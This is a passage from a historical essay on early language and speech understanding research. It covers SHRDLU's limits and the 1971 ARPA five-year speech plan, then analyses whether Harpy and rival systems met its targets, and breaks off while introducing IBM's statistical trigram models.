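SHRDLU's definitions of words were closely tied to its blocks. It defined "pick up" as grasping an object and raising the hand. Wilks pointed out that this definition would not help with a sentence like "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train". It was a procedure for one use of the phrase, and a program for ordinary English would need to recognise the others.

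The blocks also let Winograd avoid most of the ambiguity that had defeated machine translation. In *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the A.I. Paradigm* (1976), a revised version of the survey, Wilks found only one clearly ambiguous word in the whole system, "contains", which means one thing when a box contains a block and another when a stack does. Winograd's own paper has at least one more case, "pick up all of your toys", which meant putting them away in the box. A single page of a Russian science journal would contain more ambiguity than this.

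SHRDLU also had complete information about where everything was, and could work out definite answers from it. Ordinary language often depends on what is likely. Wilks's example is "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." Readers assume that the women fell because people who are shot often do, but the sentence doesn't logically require this. A program that relies on strict deduction cannot reach that conclusion, however many facts it has.

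Adding more words to these programs would not have solved their problems. In his 1975 survey, *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing*, Allen Klinger concluded that success in artificial domains could not imply much about "truly natural language". He imagined someone telling a computer that they like Chevrolets, that their house has a large garage, and that they can "get two in". The computer could not understand the last remark unless someone had told it that people keep cars in garages.

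### Did SHRDLU understand its own small world?

Winograd was among the first to describe SHRDLU's limits. In his 1973 paper he discussed the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke". If the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, "it" is the table, because people don't repair Coke bottles. If the speaker has just asked for furniture polish, "it" is the bottle, and the drink spilled on the table. To know which one broke, a listener has to work out what the speaker is trying to do. SHRDLU had a very simple version of this ability, as in the question about colour, but Winograd wrote that its rules touched "only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

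He later became more pessimistic about the approach. A comment under the forum post, citing Wikipedia, quotes him as saying that successful communication depends on "real intelligence on the part of the listener". Since computers lacked it, he thought other ways of communicating with them could work better.

In *Unexpected problems with language machines*, an interview recorded in January 2011, Minsky (2011) recalled a couple of programs from the 1960s that had "seemed quite promising" as steps towards machines that could talk about ordinary things. He said the difficulty was that highly technical subjects are usually much simpler than everyday ones. This fits LUNAR, which could handle the chemistry of moon rocks when no program could follow the story of Jack's present. In *Will machines ever understand Aesop's fables?*, recorded the same month, Minsky (2011) added that no program could yet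 read a fable and say what its moral was. Programs first managed this around 2020, about fifty years after the proposal that discussed the fox and the crow.

Some commenters on the forum post thought this judgment of SHRDLU was too harsh. One argued that SHRDLU did understand blocks, because it had an accurate model of its world and that is what understanding means. On this view, its weakness was that nobody could extend the model to more complicated things.

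SHRDLU seemed promising because it connected words to objects, acted on them correctly and could explain what it had done. When someone defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it could build one. But its understanding had gaps even when it came to blocks. When a person asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, the program answered "I don't know", because there was no example in the scene and it had no way to examine its own procedures. It then tried to stack two pyramids and failed.

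## What did the five-year speech plan of 1971 estimate, and on what grounds?

In October 1969, three years after the ALPAC report on machine translation, the committee's chairman, John Pierce, published a scathing letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In the abstract, which IEEE's *Speech Rec* (2021) reproduces, he wrote that funds had been available but "results have been less glamorous". General-purpose speech recognition seemed far away to him.

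Pierce objected mainly to the field's methods. *Pierce's harsh criticism*, a page of extracts from the letter, includes his remark that most people who built speech recognisers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Each became convinced, either through inspiration or by accepting "untested rules, schemes, or information", that he could solve the problem. Furui (2015), in a Japanese article also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises Pierce as saying that researchers had spent a great deal of time and money without gaining any basic, certain knowledge, because they were having experiences instead of doing experiments. On this view, a demonstration with a few words and one speaker did not show how far the field had come.

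Pierce also argued that a machine could not type whatever anyone said unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. His evidence was that native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because they guess what they don't hear.

SAILDART (1969), an archive of computer files from Stanford's AI laboratory, includes a draft reply by the laboratory's director, John McCarthy. He admitted that speech experiments often had obscure results and that the experimenters were often to blame. But he pointed out that when a person talks to a computer, the program may have as much information as any human listener about which messages would make sense. McCarthy put the state of the art at 100 words with 95 per cent accuracy, which he called "not good enough". He thought speech might become economically useful for limited purposes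 with computers ten times as powerful and a few more years of work.

### ARPA asks for three years

ARPA was interested in speech because people talk much faster than they type. William Woods, who had built the moon-rock program LUNAR, described the agency's request at a November 1975 meeting recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). ARPA asked a group of experts whether they could build a system in three years that would handle 10,000 words, any number of speakers and background noise, all in real time. After a couple of days they answered, "No, we can't do that at all." They thought they might be able to build a system with easier goals in five years.

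Allen Newell chaired the group, whose other members were J. Barnett, J. Forgie, C. Green, D. Klatt, J. C. R. Licklider, J. Munson, Raj Reddy and Woods. Newell and Reddy were at Carnegie-Mellon, Woods was at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), and Forgie was at Lincoln Laboratory. All three organisations later received contracts under the plan, so several of the people who made the estimate also stood to do the work.

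Licklider, one of the members, had estimated in 1960 that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. The forecast is too vague to score because it doesn't define "significant", but in 1969 McCarthy still put the limit of speech recognition at about 100 words.

The group gave no numerical probability for its own estimate. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a history that quotes the 1971 report at length, shows that the group wrote of "a reasonable chance of success" in its conclusions and a "moderate" chance in its list of targets. By 1975 Woods remembered it as "a good chance".

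### What the system had to do

The table gives the targets as KubeDojo reports them, with the speed of the computer from Reddy.

| Item | Target for 1976 | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | connected, with no pauses between words | conversations among several people |
| Speakers | many cooperative speakers of General American | strong regional or foreign accents |
| Setting | a quiet room and a good microphone | telephones and noise |
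| Adjustment | slight tuning of the system to each speaker | a stranger who starts talking at once |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words, slightly selected | the 10,000 words ARPA first wanted |
| Grammar | highly artificial | ordinary English |
| Task | for example, managing data or reporting a computer's status | open conversation, or giving advice on using a computer |
| Interaction | graceful, with a simple psychological model of the user | any measure of gracefulness |
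| Errors | under 10 per cent semantic error | a correct transcript |
| Speed | a few times real time, on a machine doing 100 million instructions per second | an immediate reply on the computers of 1971 |
| Result | a research prototype | a product, or a limit on its cost |

Connected speech was a big step because the programs the group wanted to improve on recognised isolated words, and people pronounce a word differently in the middle of a sentence. Woods described experiments in which listeners heard a single word cut from a recorded sentence and found it less intelligible than they would have expected from the same word spoken alone.

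Grammar can matter more than vocabulary size in determining how hard a speech task is. At each point in a sentence, the program chooses among the words that the grammar allows next, and the average number of these is the branching factor. In examples Reddy gave the 1975 meeting, a programming language of 37 words, used without any grammar, had a branching factor of 37. Lincoln Laboratory's task had 237 words but a branching factor of only about 7, much the same as a chess task with 31 words. The 1971 targets did not include a minimum branching factor, so a builder could meet the target of 1,000 words and still keep the program's choices easy by writing a strict grammar.

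A semantic error is a response that does not match what the speaker meant. A ten per cent limit on such errors is generous. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a person who made ten requests would have about a 35 per cent chance of being understood every time.

Reddy converted the speed target into about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. A three-second question would need 900 million instructions, which would take nine seconds on the machine the group had in mind. It would have taken 43 minutes on the PDP-10 on which Carnegie-Mellon later ran its best program, since that machine ran about 0.35 million instructions per second. The group was therefore relying on much faster computers as well as better programs. Builders could still check their programs against the target by counting instructions.

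"Many" speakers and "slight" tuning were open to interpretation, but the targets were far easier to check than Dostert's "important functional areas" of 1954. The group also answered Pierce's complaint about method by recommending that researchers share recordings and analyse them publicly, because otherwise they could not understand one another's claims.

### Using knowledge to make up for unclear sound

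The plan relied on the fact that people guess part of what they hear, which had made Pierce pessimistic. According to the plan, a program could guess too, as long as its grammar, subject and task were narrow enough.

An early program at Stanford Research Institute, which used an adapted version of the language part of Winograd's SHRDLU, shows how this could work. In *Speech Understanding Research*, Walker (1973) describes how the program analyzed the recorded command "Put the black block in the box". After "in the", it looked for an adjective. The sound matched "black", but only at the third of four levels of confidence. The recording also ended there, and the grammar did not allow a sentence to end with an adjective. The program went back, looked for a noun instead, and matched "box" at the highest level.

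The grammar had corrected a mishearing, but the program identified only "black", "block" and "box" from their sound. The researchers had typed in the other words because they had not yet written the routines to recognise them. They had tested the existing routines on just two speakers.

Carnegie-Mellon's Hearsay-I, first demonstrated in June 1972, provided stronger evidence. It recognised spoken chess moves and could use the position on the board to reject moves that made no sense. Reddy reported that it got 52 per cent of sentences right without this knowledge of meaning and up to 80 per cent with it. Chess is an unusually favourable case, since a program can work out every legal move but can't list everything a manager might ask about a budget.

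### Klatt and Stevens read speech by eye

Woods put particular weight on an experiment in which Dennis Klatt, a member of the study group, and his colleague Kenneth Stevens at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to read sentences from spectrograms. A spectrogram is a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time.

Woods, Bates and colleagues describe the two stages in *Natural Communication with Computers* (1974). In the first, each man looked at the spectrogram through a narrow slot that showed about three speech sounds at a time, so that he could not guess the words. He wrote down the sounds he saw. If he was unsure, he could write something vague, such as "back vowel", or mark a sound as possibly absent. Even with these allowances, 25 to 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

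In the second stage they could use everything they knew about English. A computer searched its dictionary for words that fitted their partial descriptions, and they worked out which of those words made a sensible sentence. They identified 96 per cent of the words. Woods said later that nearly all the remaining errors were confusions between "a" and "the", which often wouldn't change the response.

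The experts' success supported the plan, because it was good evidence that an unclear signal, together with knowledge of the language, can contain enough information to recover a sentence. The record of their searches also helped BBN design its program. When the experts got stuck on one part of a sentence, they skipped ahead and came back once they knew more. They never used the computer to look up little words like "of", apparently because they could recognise them from their place in the sentence.

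It was much weaker evidence that a machine could do the same by 1976. In the second stage the experts used all their intuition about English grammar and meaning, which no program had. Restricting the domain would reduce the knowledge a program needed, but somebody still had to write that knowledge down.

BBN's researchers also found that a program faced a harder search than people did. In *Speech Understanding Research* (Bates, Colarusso and colleagues, 1974), Woods wrote that if the program accepted loose enough matches to find most of the right words, it might find about 20 false matches for each correct one. An eight-word sentence would then have about 160 false matches, and the program would have to find the few combinations that made sense. People playing the program's part could usually return to a doubtful stretch of sound and resolve it, though difficult cases took "considerable thrashing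 around". Woods expected the program to try many more possibilities than they did, and thought it "far too early to predict" how well it would do.

BBN tried to close this gap with a method it called incremental simulation. At first, one person read the spectrogram and sent descriptions by teletype to another, who did the work of the system's grammar, meaning and overall control components. As the researchers came to understand each component, they replaced the person with a program. This was a sensible way to find out what knowledge the program needed, but it could not show how long it would take to replace the people.

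The spectrogram experiment may not have influenced the original estimate. Woods placed it "early in the program", and BBN published its first report on it in 1971, the year of the plan. Reddy recalled an "almost total lack of experience" with connected speech at the time. The group therefore had no record of similar projects on which to base a schedule, and nothing in the experiment's results favours five years over three or fifteen. The five-year estimate was a judgement by experts who had some reason to think the task was possible.

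### Five builders, then three

ARPA paid five organisations to build complete systems: BBN, Carnegie-Mellon, Lincoln Laboratory, Stanford Research Institute and System Development Corporation. Four others did specialist work. Sperry Univac, for instance, studied how stress and intonation could help a program find the important words and the boundaries between phrases.

A steering committee supervised the programme, known as Speech Understanding Research (SUR). It wanted each builder to finish a preliminary system within two years and learn from its mistakes when building the final one. In November 1973 the committee evaluated all five projects and advised ARPA on which to continue. BBN and Carnegie-Mellon kept their own projects, Stanford Research Institute and System Development Corporation combined theirs, and Lincoln Laboratory stopped building a system.

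This arrangement gave ARPA several chances of success. The 1971 group had promised only that a system could be demonstrated, so its estimate would hold if any one of the five teams reached the target. That made it safer than an estimate about a particular team.

The builders chose different subjects, which made their results harder to compare, because a 10 per cent error rate could be a much greater achievement in one task than in another. BBN started with moon rocks, the subject of LUNAR, and added travel budgets. The combined team used facts about 265 American, Soviet and British warships, and Carnegie-Mellon moved from chess to retrieving news stories.

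By November 1975, some results were good and others were far from the target. Carnegie-Mellon tested its new program, Harpy, on a programming language with a high branching factor. Reddy reported that it got 80 to 100 per cent of its training sentences right, but only 25 to 48 per cent of the test sentences. These scores counted whole sentences, so they are not directly comparable with the target, which counted errors of meaning. But they showed how much a program's score could depend on whether its builders had already used the sentences to adjust it.

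### What people expected in 1974

Halfway through the programme, Woods and colleagues at BBN wrote a passage headed "A Vision of the Five-Year Mark". Their objective was a technology that "approximates" the one in the 1971 report, with a working program to illustrate it. They thought it could probably handle some practical tasks, but they expected "significant speech understanding problems" to remain even if they met all their objectives.

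They said that the study of stress, rhythm and intonation would have to continue "far beyond" the five years, and that much would also remain to be done on combining grammar, meaning and knowledge of the speaker's purpose. The plan allowed a very restrictive grammar, but they warned that relying on one would limit what people could use the system for. BBN therefore aimed for fairly fluent English, which was more than the plan required and could make the written targets harder to meet.

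Forecasts of practical use came from RAND, which ARPA had paid to study possible applications. Rein Turn wrote in *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication* (January 1974) that current research should make talking to computers "technically and economically feasible" in "a few years". He did not expect computers to follow human conversations and point out errors of logic before the 1980s.

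RAND was not building a system, so its forecast was open-ended. It went further than the estimate of the 1971 group, which proposed to build a research prototype and did not promise that anyone could afford to use it.

Five months later, Turn, Hoffman and Lippiatt (1974) gave a more detailed and cautious forecast in *Military Applications of Speech Understanding Systems*. They expected the first prototypes in four or five years, in 1978 or 1979. They seem to have meant military prototypes, since they mentioned that research laboratories already had some. They expected the armed forces to start with isolated words and move gradually to continuous speech. They thought typewriters that took dictation and machines that translated foreign speech might be possible in the 1980s and 1990s.

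Turn and colleagues hoped that cheaper computers would make all this affordable. But they could not estimate the cost of a working system, because there was "virtually no information available" on what the parts of the experimental systems cost. Turn therefore had very little basis for saying in January that speech would be economically feasible within a few years.

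## Did the 1971 estimate come true?

One program met the 1971 targets on time. In September 1976 Harpy, a speech program from Carnegie-Mellon University with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, misunderstood about 5 per cent of spoken requests for computer science articles. The 1971 limit was just under 10 per cent. Hearsay-II, from the same university, came close to that limit, while the systems from Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and System Development Corporation (SDC) misunderstood more than half of what people said.

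### Hearsay-I and Dragon

The Carnegie-Mellon group built several "throw-away" systems and compared them, rather than trying to design its final system from the start. Reddy counted 10 to 15 design decisions in a speech program, each with 3 to 10 workable options, and estimated that there were between one million and a hundred million possible designs. The choices also affected one another, so the researchers could not test them one at a time.

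Hearsay-I, the chess program of 1972, had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning. One module proposed a word and the others checked it. The program always worked on whichever partial sentence looked best, which was fast when the early guesses were right. It got 21 per cent of sentences wrong on chess, for which the researchers had trained it carefully, and 69 per cent wrong over a wide range of tasks.

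James Baker's Dragon, first demonstrated in April 1974, combined pronunciation, grammar and knowledge of the task in a single network rather than in separate modules. Every route through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence, and each step along a route had a probability. Dragon followed all the routes at once and chose the one that best matched the recording overall, so it could never discard the right answer too early. It got 51 per cent of sentences wrong across its tasks, which was better than Hearsay-I, but it ran five to ten times more slowly.

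Bruce Lowerre, a graduate student, compared the two programs to find out which design choices mattered. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes the resulting program, which kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities and followed only a few of the best paths.

### How Harpy recognised a sentence

Most of the work happened before anyone spoke, when a program called a knowledge compiler combined everything the researchers had written down about the task into one network. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny grammar that allows six sentences. A speaker can say "please help me" or "please help us", or can say "please show me" or "please show us" followed by "everything" or "something".

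The compiler first turned the grammar into a network of words. "Please" led to "help" and "show", and each of those led to its own "me" and "us". The compiler then replaced every word with a small graph of the ways people pronounce it. Finally, it adjusted the pronunciations where words met, because neighbouring sounds affect each other. In "please show", for instance, the "z" sound at the end of "please" often disappears into the "sh".

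The finished network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 nodes, each representing one short speech sound. The compiler took 13 hours to build it on a PDP-10 computer.

Harpy cut each recording into short segments and scored how well each one matched its stored examples of speech sounds. It then moved through the network one segment at a time. At each step, it extended every surviving path to the nodes that could come next and added the new score to the path's total. If two paths reached the same node, it kept the better one. Then it dropped every path whose total was too far behind the best. This method is called beam search, and the largest gap allowed is the beam width.

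Suppose someone says "please help us" to a program with the six-sentence grammar. The scores below are invented, and each word counts as a single segment to keep the example short. A score is a penalty for a poor match, so lower is better. The beam width is 5.

| After word | Path | New penalty | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | please | 2 | 2 | keep |
| 2 | please show | 4 | 6 | keep |
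| 2 | please help | 6 | 8 | keep |
| 3 | please show us | 2 | 8 | keep |
| 3 | please help us | 2 | 10 | keep |
| 3 | please show me | 9 | 15 | drop |
| 3 | please help me | 9 | 17 | drop |

The speaker mumbled the second word, so "show" matched the sound better than "help". A program that kept only the leading path would have dropped the correct one, but the beam kept both. After the third word, "please show us" was still ahead, but the recording ended and the grammar does not allow that as a complete sentence, which left only "please help us".

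With a beam width of 1, the program would have lost the correct sentence at the second word. With a very wide beam, it would have kept every path and been as slow as Dragon. Harpy's builders chose the width by trial and error. The number of surviving paths then depended on how close their totals were. When the sound was unclear, many paths had similar totals and the search slowed down, but few survived when one path was well ahead. Harpy typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the nodes, or roughly 450 out of 15,000.

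### How Hearsay-II did the same job

Hearsay-II was the university's larger and in some ways more ambitious project. Its designers wanted a program that could handle speech that strayed from the expected grammar, which Harpy could not do. They also doubted that every kind of knowledge would fit into one network.

They therefore wrote about a dozen independent modules that communicated through a shared record called a blackboard. One module might write down a possible syllable, a second would add the words that contained that syllable, and a third would search for words that could form a phrase. A scheduler estimated which waiting action was most promising and ran it next.

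Erman and colleagues follow the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" through the program. Hearsay-II divided the 2.25-second recording into segments, grouped them into syllables and looked up the words that fitted, typically about 50 for each syllable. It looked for short runs of words that seemed reliable, then worked outwards from them, using the grammar to predict neighbouring words and checking each prediction against the sound. Its candidates along the way included phrases that began "are Reddy or" and "are you always". After choosing the right sentence, it turned the question into an instruction to narrow the current list of articles to those by the two authors.

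The program needed this elaborate search because its first guesses, made from sound alone, included only about 75 per cent of the words the speaker had said. In one experiment, the scheduler, which worked on the most promising pieces first, reduced the share of sentences with any wrong word from 48 to 29 per cent, in less than half the computing time.

### The scores in September 1976

Erman and colleagues reprint the final scores from a 1979 review of the programme. BBN's system, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), answered questions about planning travel. The last column gives the computing needed for each second of speech, in millions of instructions.

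| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Words | Branching factor | Semantic error | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 target | not set | "many" | 1,000 | not set | under 10% | about 300 |
| Harpy | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 1,011 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 man | 1,011 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 men | 1,097 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 man | 1,000 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

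Harpy's result was fairly solid. It got about nine of the 184 sentences wrong, or 5 per cent. If the mistakes were independent, that is consistent with a true error rate of about 2.6 to 9 per cent, all within the target. The speakers used an ordinary close-talking microphone in a computer terminal room, which was noisier than the quiet room in the plan. Each speaker first recorded about 20 sentences so the researchers could tune the program, and the plan allowed slight tuning.

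A three-second question took 84 million instructions to process. The fast machine that the plan assumed would have finished in under a second, which was better than the group had asked for. The researchers did not have such a machine, and on their PDP-10 the same question took four minutes. Reddy put the cost at $5 a sentence.

Harpy met every numerical target. Whether five people count as "many" speakers is debatable, and nobody reported a score for "graceful interaction". Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, called Harpy the only system that clearly met and exceeded the specifications.

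The Hearsay-II team gave three reasons why Harpy beat their own program on the same test. Harpy ran so efficiently that it could keep doubtful paths in its search for longer. It had better rules for the sounds where words meet. Its builders had also settled the design earlier and spent far more time testing and adjusting it, while the Hearsay-II team assembled its final set of modules in August 1976, a month before the deadline. BBN also made major changes late.

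The other two systems scored low partly because their tasks were harder. BBN had aimed for fairly fluent English, so HWIM had to choose among many more possible words, and neither HWIM nor SDC's system had training sentences from its speakers. But a harder grammar doesn't fully explain the low scores, since SDC's system had a lower branching factor than HWIM and still made more errors. SDC was also supposed to be working with Stanford Research Institute, whose half of the joint system only ever ran with a simulated recogniser.

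### Why the published figures disagree

Accounts of Harpy give its error rate as 3 per cent or 5 per cent, and both are correct. Reddy reported that it got 3 per cent of words wrong and misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences. Sentences in this task averaged about seven words, so if the wrong words had been spread randomly, about 19 per cent of sentences would have contained at least one. Many of the wrong words must not have stopped Harpy from understanding the sentence, or they must often have occurred together in the same sentence.

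The researchers counted an answer from Hearsay-II as right if the program sent the database exactly the same query it would have sent for a perfect transcript.

Harpy was also tested on an easier task, recognising strings of spoken digits. It got 2 per cent of words wrong after tuning to the speaker, and 7 per cent across 20 speakers without tuning. Over a telephone line, the error rate without tuning rose to as much as 11 per cent. These results are unrelated to the 1,011-word target.

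Hearsay-II's results are more confusing because the researchers tested it at different times with different sentences and grammars. When the programme officially ended, Hearsay-II misunderstood 9 per cent of 22 sentences with the simpler grammar. Reddy's paper of the following year gives 16 per cent for that grammar, from about 100 sentences of training data, and 26 per cent for a more complex one. After three more months of work, the team tested Hearsay-II on 23 new sentences and again reported 9 per cent.

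Hearsay-II's 9 per cent error rate amounts to two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third would have put it over the limit. If its true error rate was Reddy's 16 per cent, it would still have had about a 29 per cent chance of making no more than two mistakes in such a short test. So although the reported score is within the limit, the evidence that Hearsay-II met the target is weak.

### Did the grammar make the task easy?

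People who dismissed Harpy's success usually pointed out that its grammar meant it never had to choose among all 1,011 words at once. Harpy's branching factor was 33, which still sounds demanding.

However, an average branching factor doesn't show how much the number of allowed words varies. Suppose a grammar allows only one word at half the positions in a sentence and 65 at the other half. The branching factor is (1 + 65) ÷ 2 = 33, even though the program has no decision to make at half the positions.

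Perplexity is a fairer measure. Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that his speech group at IBM introduced it because the ARPA teams were using branching factor, which he called a "false measure". It comes from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice among *n* equally likely words has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits, and the perplexity is 2 raised to the average entropy per word:

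- With one possible word, the entropy is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- With 65 possible words, it is log₂ 65, or about 6.02 bits.
- The average is 3.01 bits, so the perplexity is 2^3.01, or about 8.

The task is therefore about as hard as one with eight equally likely words at every position. If an eight-word sentence has four free choices among 65 words and four forced ones, about 18 million sentences are possible. With 33 choices at every position, there would be 1.4 trillion, nearly 80,000 times as many.

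Harpy's real grammar was uneven in this way. According to Erman and colleagues, an average of 17 words could follow each word, but the standard deviation was about 51. As many as 300 words could follow words like "about" and "on", since a speaker might name any topic or author. The average also depended on the method of counting. Their paper and the table it reprints give averages of 10, 17 and 33 for what seems to be the same grammar, and the test sentences had averages of 36 and 40.

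None of these figures is a perplexity, but they allow a rough estimate of it. A grammar in which 95 per cent of words allow five successors and 5 per cent allow 240 would have the same average (17) and standard deviation (51) as the real one, and a perplexity of about 6. Positions where many words could come next probably came up more often in actual questions, because people were asking about topics and authors. If they made up one position in seven, the average would rise to 39, close to the figure for the test sentences, but the perplexity would still be only about 9. The true perplexity would be lower if people used some of the allowed words more often than others.

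An experiment with Hearsay-II supports the critics more directly. The team ran the same 34 test sentences with different vocabularies and grammars:

| Vocabulary | Grammar | Average choices in the test | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | tightest | 10 | 5.9% |
| 500 words | tightest | 18 | 5.9% |
| 1,011 words | tightest | 36 | 11.8% |
| 250 words | loosest | 27 | 20.6% |

Quadrupling the vocabulary doubled the error rate, but loosening the grammar of the smallest vocabulary more than tripled it. With the loose grammar, the 250-word task had fewer choices on average than the 1,011-word task, yet the program did worse on it. Erman and colleagues explain that the choices in the larger task were concentrated in a few places, while those in the smaller one were spread more evenly. The test was small, as 20.6 per cent is only seven sentences, but the results are consistent with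 the arithmetic.

Later work found an even larger effect. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling* gives results that Lee published in 1988 for a 997-word task. With no restrictions on word order, the recogniser got 29.4 per cent of words wrong. Adding a list of which words could follow which cut this to 6.3 per cent, almost four-fifths fewer errors, with the same sounds and vocabulary.

The critics were right that the grammar accounted for much of the system's success, and that "1,000 words" gave an inflated idea of what Harpy could do. But this doesn't make the estimate false, because the 1971 targets allowed an artificial grammar from the start, and nobody at Carnegie-Mellon loosened the test afterwards.

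### Two verdicts from interested parties

Reddy's favourable judgment of the plan is accurate if the plan is judged by the group's written prediction. The group proposed that a system would be ready to demonstrate in 1976, and a system was ready that year.

The 1971 estimate also described the chance of success as only moderate. Four systems reached the final tests. One clearly passed, one passed a test of only a handful of sentences, and two failed badly. If ARPA had funded only BBN or only SDC, the estimate would not have come true. Reddy credited his group's success mainly to its throw-away systems, which were part of that laboratory's method rather than the plan.

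Jelinek was much less impressed. In his 2009 lecture he said the programme was judged a success at the end because it "met its goals", and he put those three words in sceptical quotation marks. He thought the best program was Dragon, not Harpy, because it used statistics while the others relied on templates and hand-written rules.

Jelinek had his own stake in the matter. He had directed IBM's competing research, and IBM had hired James Baker and his wife Janet, also a speech researcher, from Carnegie-Mellon. His memory of the programme was also unreliable. He said it lasted six years instead of five, and his examples of its sentences are questions about ships, such as whether a vessel has enough fuel to reach port. Those come from Resource Management, the later task on which Lee reported his results. Jelinek may have been thinking of SDC's system, which did answer questions about warships.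 The perplexity he recalled is therefore not reliable evidence of Harpy's. It doesn't match Resource Management either, since MIT OpenCourseWare gives a far higher figure for that task, about 60 with the word-pair list.

Jelinek's scepticism about the goals doesn't depend on these details. He and Reddy could both accept that Harpy scored 95 per cent and still judge it differently, because Reddy was comparing it with a plan that many people had thought impossible, and Jelinek was comparing it with the problem of recognising ordinary speech. Jelinek's own group took up that problem around 1978, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and no artificial grammar.

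### Why ARPA paid for no direct successor

Funding was in doubt ten months before the final tests. In his opening remarks at a November 1975 workshop, recorded by Science Applications, Inc., Major David Carlstrom of ARPA said that funding was "reaching a very strained point" and that the programme would end in another year. ARPA wanted to keep the technology advancing, but would probably find it hard to pay as much as before. Carlstrom was not disappointed with the research, and said speech recognition was reaching a milestone because people could now demonstrate things that had not been realistic earlier.

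Poor scores in 1976 therefore cannot have been the original reason for the cut, though they may have made it harder to reverse. The plan was to build a research prototype in five years, so the agency could stop at that point without breaking any commitment.

By the end of 1977, government money for speech was moving from basic research to the development of usable equipment. NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977) contains the papers from a meeting that December, where Commander Mike Curran of the US Navy noted "the termination of the ARPA SUR Program". He said government and industry together were still spending more on speech than before, and over a dozen government agencies were supporting such work. Companies were building recognisers for very specific markets.

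Harpy was of little use to such a buyer because a pilot could not wait four minutes for a reply, and each change to the grammar required recompiling the network. Faster computers would eventually solve both problems, but Curran's audience wanted equipment for the command and control systems of the next few years.

The agency was also slow to assess the programme's results. In *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, Lea describes a July 1977 contract from the armed services and ARPA to review the whole programme, whose cost he puts at $15 million. He and his colleague June Shoup visited the laboratories and asked each team what it would do with one more year, or with five. That December, Carlstrom expected their report within another year. Active development of Hearsay-II had already ended at the end of 1976.

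One of the reviewers' first conclusions was that speech programs needed better analysis of the sounds themselves, which would take more basic research at a time when sponsors were paying for less of it. The results also did not suggest an obvious next project. The simplest system had performed best, but its builders were unsure how far they could extend it, and the systems with richer language had done badly. A limited budget, changed priorities and the lack of a clear next step seem enough to explain why ARPA did not fund another five years.

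### How success came to look like failure

A programme that ends without a successor looks like a failure, especially to people who never saw its targets. Anyone who had worked on HWIM or with SDC's system could also truthfully say that the system had missed those targets by a wide margin.

Others had hoped for more than the plan offered. ARPA had first wanted a 10,000-word system, and in 1974 RAND's Rein Turn forecast affordable speech systems. The 1971 group had promised neither, but a disappointed reader in the late 1970s might not have remembered who had promised what.

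Curran's test for a new technology was different: "whether we achieve successful applications". He was optimistic that speech would pass. Harpy could not have passed in 1976 because it cost $5 a sentence.

Harpy's builders knew it was far from the system ARPA had originally wanted. Reddy wrote in 1977 that its design needed a lot of memory and would be hard to extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words with more complex grammar. He did not think the limit was insurmountable, and his group was already working on a version called Locust that kept most of the network on disk.

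## How long did machine speech and language take in the end?

By 1984, machines could type what one careful speaker dictated, and by 1995 they could transcribe strangers reading the news. By 2017, they matched professional transcribers on one test of telephone conversation. Everyday translation and open-ended conversation arrived between about 2016 and 2023. Most of this progress came after researchers stopped writing rules about language and had computers estimate probabilities from large numbers of examples.

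### Choosing the most probable words

IBM started its speech group in 1972 because, as Jelinek recalled, the company feared that computers would become powerful enough for every existing need and its business would dry up. Someone suggested speech recognition because it would use so much computing.

Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both trained in information theory, which studies how to recover a message from a noisy channel, and they treated speech as such a message. The speaker has a string of words, W, in mind, and the voice, the room and the microphone turn it into a sound, A. The program's best guess at the words is the W with the highest P(W|A), the probability of those words given that sound.

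Nobody could estimate this directly, because no two recordings are identical. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, breaks it into more manageable parts:

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) ÷ P(A)

The program compares sentences for the same recording, so P(A) is constant and the program only has to look for the W that maximises P(A|W)P(W). The acoustic model estimates P(A|W), the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The language model estimates P(W), the probability that anyone would say those words.

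For the acoustic model, IBM's program labelled each hundredth of a second of sound with one of 200 standard symbols. It represented each word as a hidden Markov model, a chain of states with probabilities for producing each symbol and for moving to the next state. A computer could estimate these probabilities from recordings of known sentences. Baker's Dragon had used the same kind of model at Carnegie-Mellon.

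The language model was harder. The researchers knew how likely each sentence was in an artificial grammar, but not in ordinary English. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, told them not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did. At the suggestion of John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, they used trigrams, or three-word sequences, and predicted each word from the two before it:

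P(meeting starts at nine) ≈ P(meeting starts) × P(at | meeting starts) × P(nine | starts at)

Suppose someone dictates this sentence, and the last word sounds slightly more like "mine" than "nine". The following numbers are invented. In a million words of office letters, "starts at" occurs 40 times, but never before "nine" or "mine". "At" occurs 5,000 times, including 100 times before "nine" and once before "mine". "Nine" occurs 200 times in all, and "mine" 100 times.

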